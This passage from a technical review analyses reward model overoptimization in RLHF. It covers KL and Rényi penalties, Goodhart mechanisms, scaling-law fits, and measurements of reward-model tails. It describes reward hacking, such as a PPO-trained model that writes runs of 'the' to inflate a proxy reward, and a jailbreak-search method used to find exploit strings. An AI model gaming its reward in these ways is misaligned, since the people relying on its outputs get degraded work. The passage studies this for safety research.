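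In their other environments, what they measured the divergence over mattered more than which divergence they used. In one, the policy controlled a simulated diabetes patient's insulin. A policy can stay close to the base policy in each dose and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalizing KL divergence between the doses gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. Penalizing KL divergence between the situations and doses that the policies actually reached gave −48,900, and chi-squared improved this only to −47,600. The two ways of measuring are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply. Kwa and colleagues add that changing what the divergence is measured over doesn't remove the weakness they found in KL.

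The Rényi divergences put all of these limits on one scale. The divergence of order α is

D_α = ln( E_π[ (π/π₀)^(α−1) ] ) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. The table applies the divergence at three values of α to the policies discussed so far, using the error with tail t⁻³ and ranking outputs by error alone.

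| Policy | Rise in mean error | KL | Order 2 | Infinite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10, t = 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 | 16.1 |
| c = 10, t = 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 29.9 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Best-of-100 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |

By KL the two exploiting policies look safest, and by the other measures they look much the most dangerous.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average proxy reward finite. Their theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0, up to scale, which includes many heavy tails but not t⁻³. For t⁻³, any order above 1.5 is enough, by a separate argument using Hölder's inequality. The theorem limits how far the proxy can be inflated but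 doesn't show that V improves.

They also trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on scores from a small reward model, after raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes extreme scores far more extreme. A stronger reward model supplied the gold reward. Under the KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the base. Under penalties of order 2 to 10, it typically rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar when the policy produced nonsense strings of tokens that a reward model scores highly.

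These results are encouraging, but the setup gave the Rényi penalties an advantage. Zhang and colleagues set β = 1 throughout, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher-order penalties were at least as large as the KL penalty for the same policy. A KL run with a larger β might also have avoided the collapse. In addition, the KL divergence grew during the collapse, whereas it approaches zero in Theorem 1.

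Their theorem also doesn't cover the way they trained, because they subtracted a penalty instead of imposing a fixed limit. Best-of-n has a Rényi divergence of at most ln n at every order, but its average reward grows faster than ln n when the reward has a tail like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1. So the penalized objective still has no maximum when rewards of this kind are unlimited, although the policy now has to move ever further from the base to keep raising it. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem when the proxy has finite variance, because √χ² eventually outgrows any gain in reward.

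## How the theory compares with measured overoptimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true utility changes as a language model is optimized harder against a flawed reward, and found that it rises at first and then falls. Heavy-tailed errors would explain the fall, but the reward models that researchers have examined since mostly have light-tailed scores.

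### Gold reward rises, then falls

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model in place of people. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, which they treated as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward. With d = √KL, two formulas fit the results:

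Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the base policy. The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to that level at about 2.7 times its peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Both curves then keep falling without limit.

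Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

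The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization and two similar methods, which train the language model directly on preference data. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries in place of the gold reward, and the reinforcement learning formula fit their win rates well. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fit about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Neither formula can hold for arbitrarily large d, because a win rate can't go below zero.

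### The KL penalty acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one and varied its strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base policy. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against divergence, much as ending training early would. At a given divergence, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable gain in gold reward, so the extra proxy reward was essentially all error. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

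They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and concluded that KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. They noted that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a policy's behavior within a small KL budget. Theorem 1 is a later, extreme version of this point. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does. The early-stopping result supports this conclusion without assuming heavy tails.

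### Why independent normal errors can't explain the fall

For regressional Goodhart, Gao and colleagues derive a formula that in the notation used here is

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

V rises in a straight line with the score if V and X are independent and normal, and approximately so if V is normal and X stays within a narrow range. Theorem 6 generalizes one consequence, that V grows without limit.

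Under best-of-n, this model predicts that gold reward rises almost linearly with d, because the expected maximum of n standard normal draws is between 1.28 and 1.36 times d for every n from 2 to 60,000. Independent normal errors can therefore explain the α in the fitted formula but not the β. Gao and colleagues wrote that, since gold reward fell, either the noise must violate the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart must be involved.

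They expected extremal Goodhart to be mainly responsible. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy could learn to reward length, and optimization could then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They attributed the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart and part of the α term to regressional Goodhart. Causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data. It could occur if informative answers tend to be long, because making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative. They did not expect adversarial Goodhart, since their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

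This division is an interpretation, as the experiments did not separate the mechanisms, but it leads to a testable prediction. Suppose developers collect new human feedback and retrain the reward model k times, moving the policy a distance d/k each time. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining adds βd·log k to the gold reward by reducing the extremal losses. It does nothing about the regressional losses in α.

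Independent heavy-tailed errors could also produce the rise and fall, but under best-of-n they can't push average V below the base policy's level. The fitted formulas do go below it. If the gold reward clearly fell below its starting point, independent errors could not be the whole explanation, however heavy their tails.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They had the models score both random token strings and text written by Llama 2 7B-chat, then compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions. They also used the Hill estimator, which averages how far the largest values exceed a cutoff on a logarithmic scale. If a tail falls as t⁻ᵃ, the estimate should settle near 1/a.

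Li, Qian and Mou (2026) later examined a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They repeatedly sampled a small model's completions of partial answers to competition math problems and fitted a normal curve to the top fifth of the reward scores.

| Reward model | What it scored | Upper tail of the scores |
|---|---|---|
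| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens | About normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens | Heavier than normal, otherwise unclear |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 Llama texts of up to 133 tokens | About normal |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 5,000 completions of each of two partial answers | Very close to normal |

The result for Starling on random strings is unclear. Its Hill estimate was around 0.20 at the highest values, which would correspond to a tail falling as t⁻⁵, but the estimate fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the Llama texts, because nobody would use a model that writes random tokens as a base policy.

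A sample of 16,000 texts says little about events rarer than one in 16,000, though, and the KL-cheap policies described earlier rely on errors that occur once in a billion outputs or less. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring strings with an algorithm that people use to find jailbreaks. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, and Llama had a log-probability of about −1,340 of writing it. If a policy used this string 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, the divergence would be

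0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and the average score would rise by only 0.01 · (2.24 − 0.33), or about 0.02. For the same 13.35 nats, you could keep just the top one in 630,000 of Llama's own outputs, which would gain far more.

Using the string once in 100,000 outputs would add only 0.013 nats of divergence, but the string would have to score about 100,000 to raise the average by 1. A more fluent exploit would require less divergence, but it would still raise the average little without a far higher score. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out such an exploit. Tails can also change during training, as Zhang and colleagues found when policies exploited a reward model with strings of tokens.

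These are all measurements of the score U, but the theorems are about the error X. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise huge values of V and X would have to cancel out. They consider such cancellation unlikely in practice. It would happen if a reward model gave ordinary scores to a few disastrous answers, and the scores would still look light-tailed.

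In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts and found that they varied widely. However, they scaled rewards to a maximum of 1 and called a tail heavy when many responses scored near that maximum. Thomas and Kwa's theory instead concerns rare, enormous scores, so these estimates aren't evidence for the kind of tail it describes. The selection experiments in *Best-of-Tails* are more relevant, because some used math and multiple-choice questions whose answers a program could check. Accuracy under best-of-n typically rose and then fell as n increased to 1,024, so the fall isn't just a result of using one reward model to judge another.

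### What happens with artificial heavy tails

The real reward models looked light-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues demonstrated catastrophic Goodhart with errors they deliberately made heavy-tailed. One demonstration was the best-of-n simulation described earlier. It doesn't show what errors real reward models make, because the researchers chose the distributions of V and X.

In the other demonstration, they used actual reinforcement learning, training Pythia 1B with PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF. They treated a reward model's output as the true utility and created the proxy reward by adding an error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 0.5 and limited responses to 256 tokens.

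Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with too many uses of "the". Later, it wrote long runs of "the" and little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This partly resolves the earlier doubt about whether training could find extreme errors. It can if there is a gradual path to them, as there was here, where each additional "the" increased the reward. An exploit that increases the reward only when a rare string is complete would be much harder to find.

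Anyone reading this policy's later outputs would notice the problem immediately, unlike with the policies in Theorem 1. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it. But clipping has a drawback when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. For example, clipped rewards give a stock-trading agent no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one.

### Dependence between error and utility

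Theorem 4 implies that strong optimization should work if errors are light-tailed and independent of V. Gold reward fell anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors are not independent. Optimizing for high error may activate features of the proxy that are bad by the true standard, such as excessive length. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that high-scoring outputs would at least not be worse than others.

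They leave two other explanations open. Better search methods might still find heavy tails in open reward models. Or OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

Theorem 4 describes only the limit of strong optimization, so light-tailed, independent errors can still make V fall for a while. Suppose V is standard normal and one output in 100 gets a bonus of 10 points regardless of its quality. Under best-of-n, expected V reaches 1.54 at n = 25. It then falls to about 0.82 near n = 230, because the output with the highest score usually has a bonus and there are only a few such outputs to choose from. By n = 10,000 there are about 100 of them, and expected V has risen to 2.5. If the bonus were much rarer, the recovery would come beyond n = 60,000, and a sample of 16,000 scores could easily miss the bonus.

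If the error is independent of V and has a log-concave density, as normal and exponential errors do, expected V never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of V. So the argument that error and V are dependent is strong if real errors are close to normal across their whole range, and weaker if reward models have rare, isolated flaws.

You also can't tell from a best-of-n curve alone whether the cause is heavy-tailed error or error that depends on V, because the distinction is partly a matter of scale. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would pick the same outputs if you squeezed heavy-tailed scores into the range from 0 to 1 without changing their order. If V is light-tailed, the new error is light-tailed too, but it now depends on V. Reinforcement learning is different because it weighs the size of the reward against the KL penalty.

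*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this by replacing scores with ranks. Its main theorem is that under best-of-n, any bounded, non-negative true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is too strong as stated. Suppose true reward is 1 for the lowest 90 percent of outputs by proxy score, 0 from there to the 99.9th percentile, 1 up to the 99.999th, and 0 above that. Average true reward is then 0.90 at n = 1, 0.07 at n = 30, 0.92 at n = 3,000 and nearly 0 at n = 1,000,000, so it turns twice. The conclusion holds if average true reward has a single peak along the proxy's ranking. A rise and fall then requires only that the very top-ranked outputs be worse than those somewhat below them.

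### Too little preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, trace the limit on useful optimization to a shortage of data. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses are suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons of pairs of responses and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

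σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first part is the usual limit of √(2K) standard deviations for a normal reward. The second comes from counting the responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and about 2pM of these suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most about √(2·log(2pM)) standard deviations above average. To show that a policy can come close to this, Aouad and colleagues use all M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) responses. The gain then grows at the same rate, √min(log M, K), up to a constant factor. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

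They tested how the highest gold reward a proxy reaches depends on M, the number of comparisons it was trained on. The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A linear fit in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation with clean labels and about 95 to 96 percent with noisy ones. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40 percent.

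The fits do not clearly distinguish √log M from log M, because each used only ten trained proxies and the two functions are almost linearly related over this range. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, log M explained 99.0 percent of the variation and √log M explained 99.2 percent. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the scores were skewed toward low values, which makes exceptionally good responses rarer than the model assumes.

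This limit does not require heavy tails, but the theory explains only why gold reward stops rising, not why it falls. Its ideal proxy gives each response the expected true reward given the data, so proxy and gold rewards agree on average for every policy, and a larger KL budget never lowers gold reward. This proxy's errors still depend on V, since it scores the best responses too low and the worst too high, so dependence alone is not enough to make gold reward fall. The proxy must also overestimate the responses it scores highest, as a trained reward model can when optimization produces responses unlike its training data.
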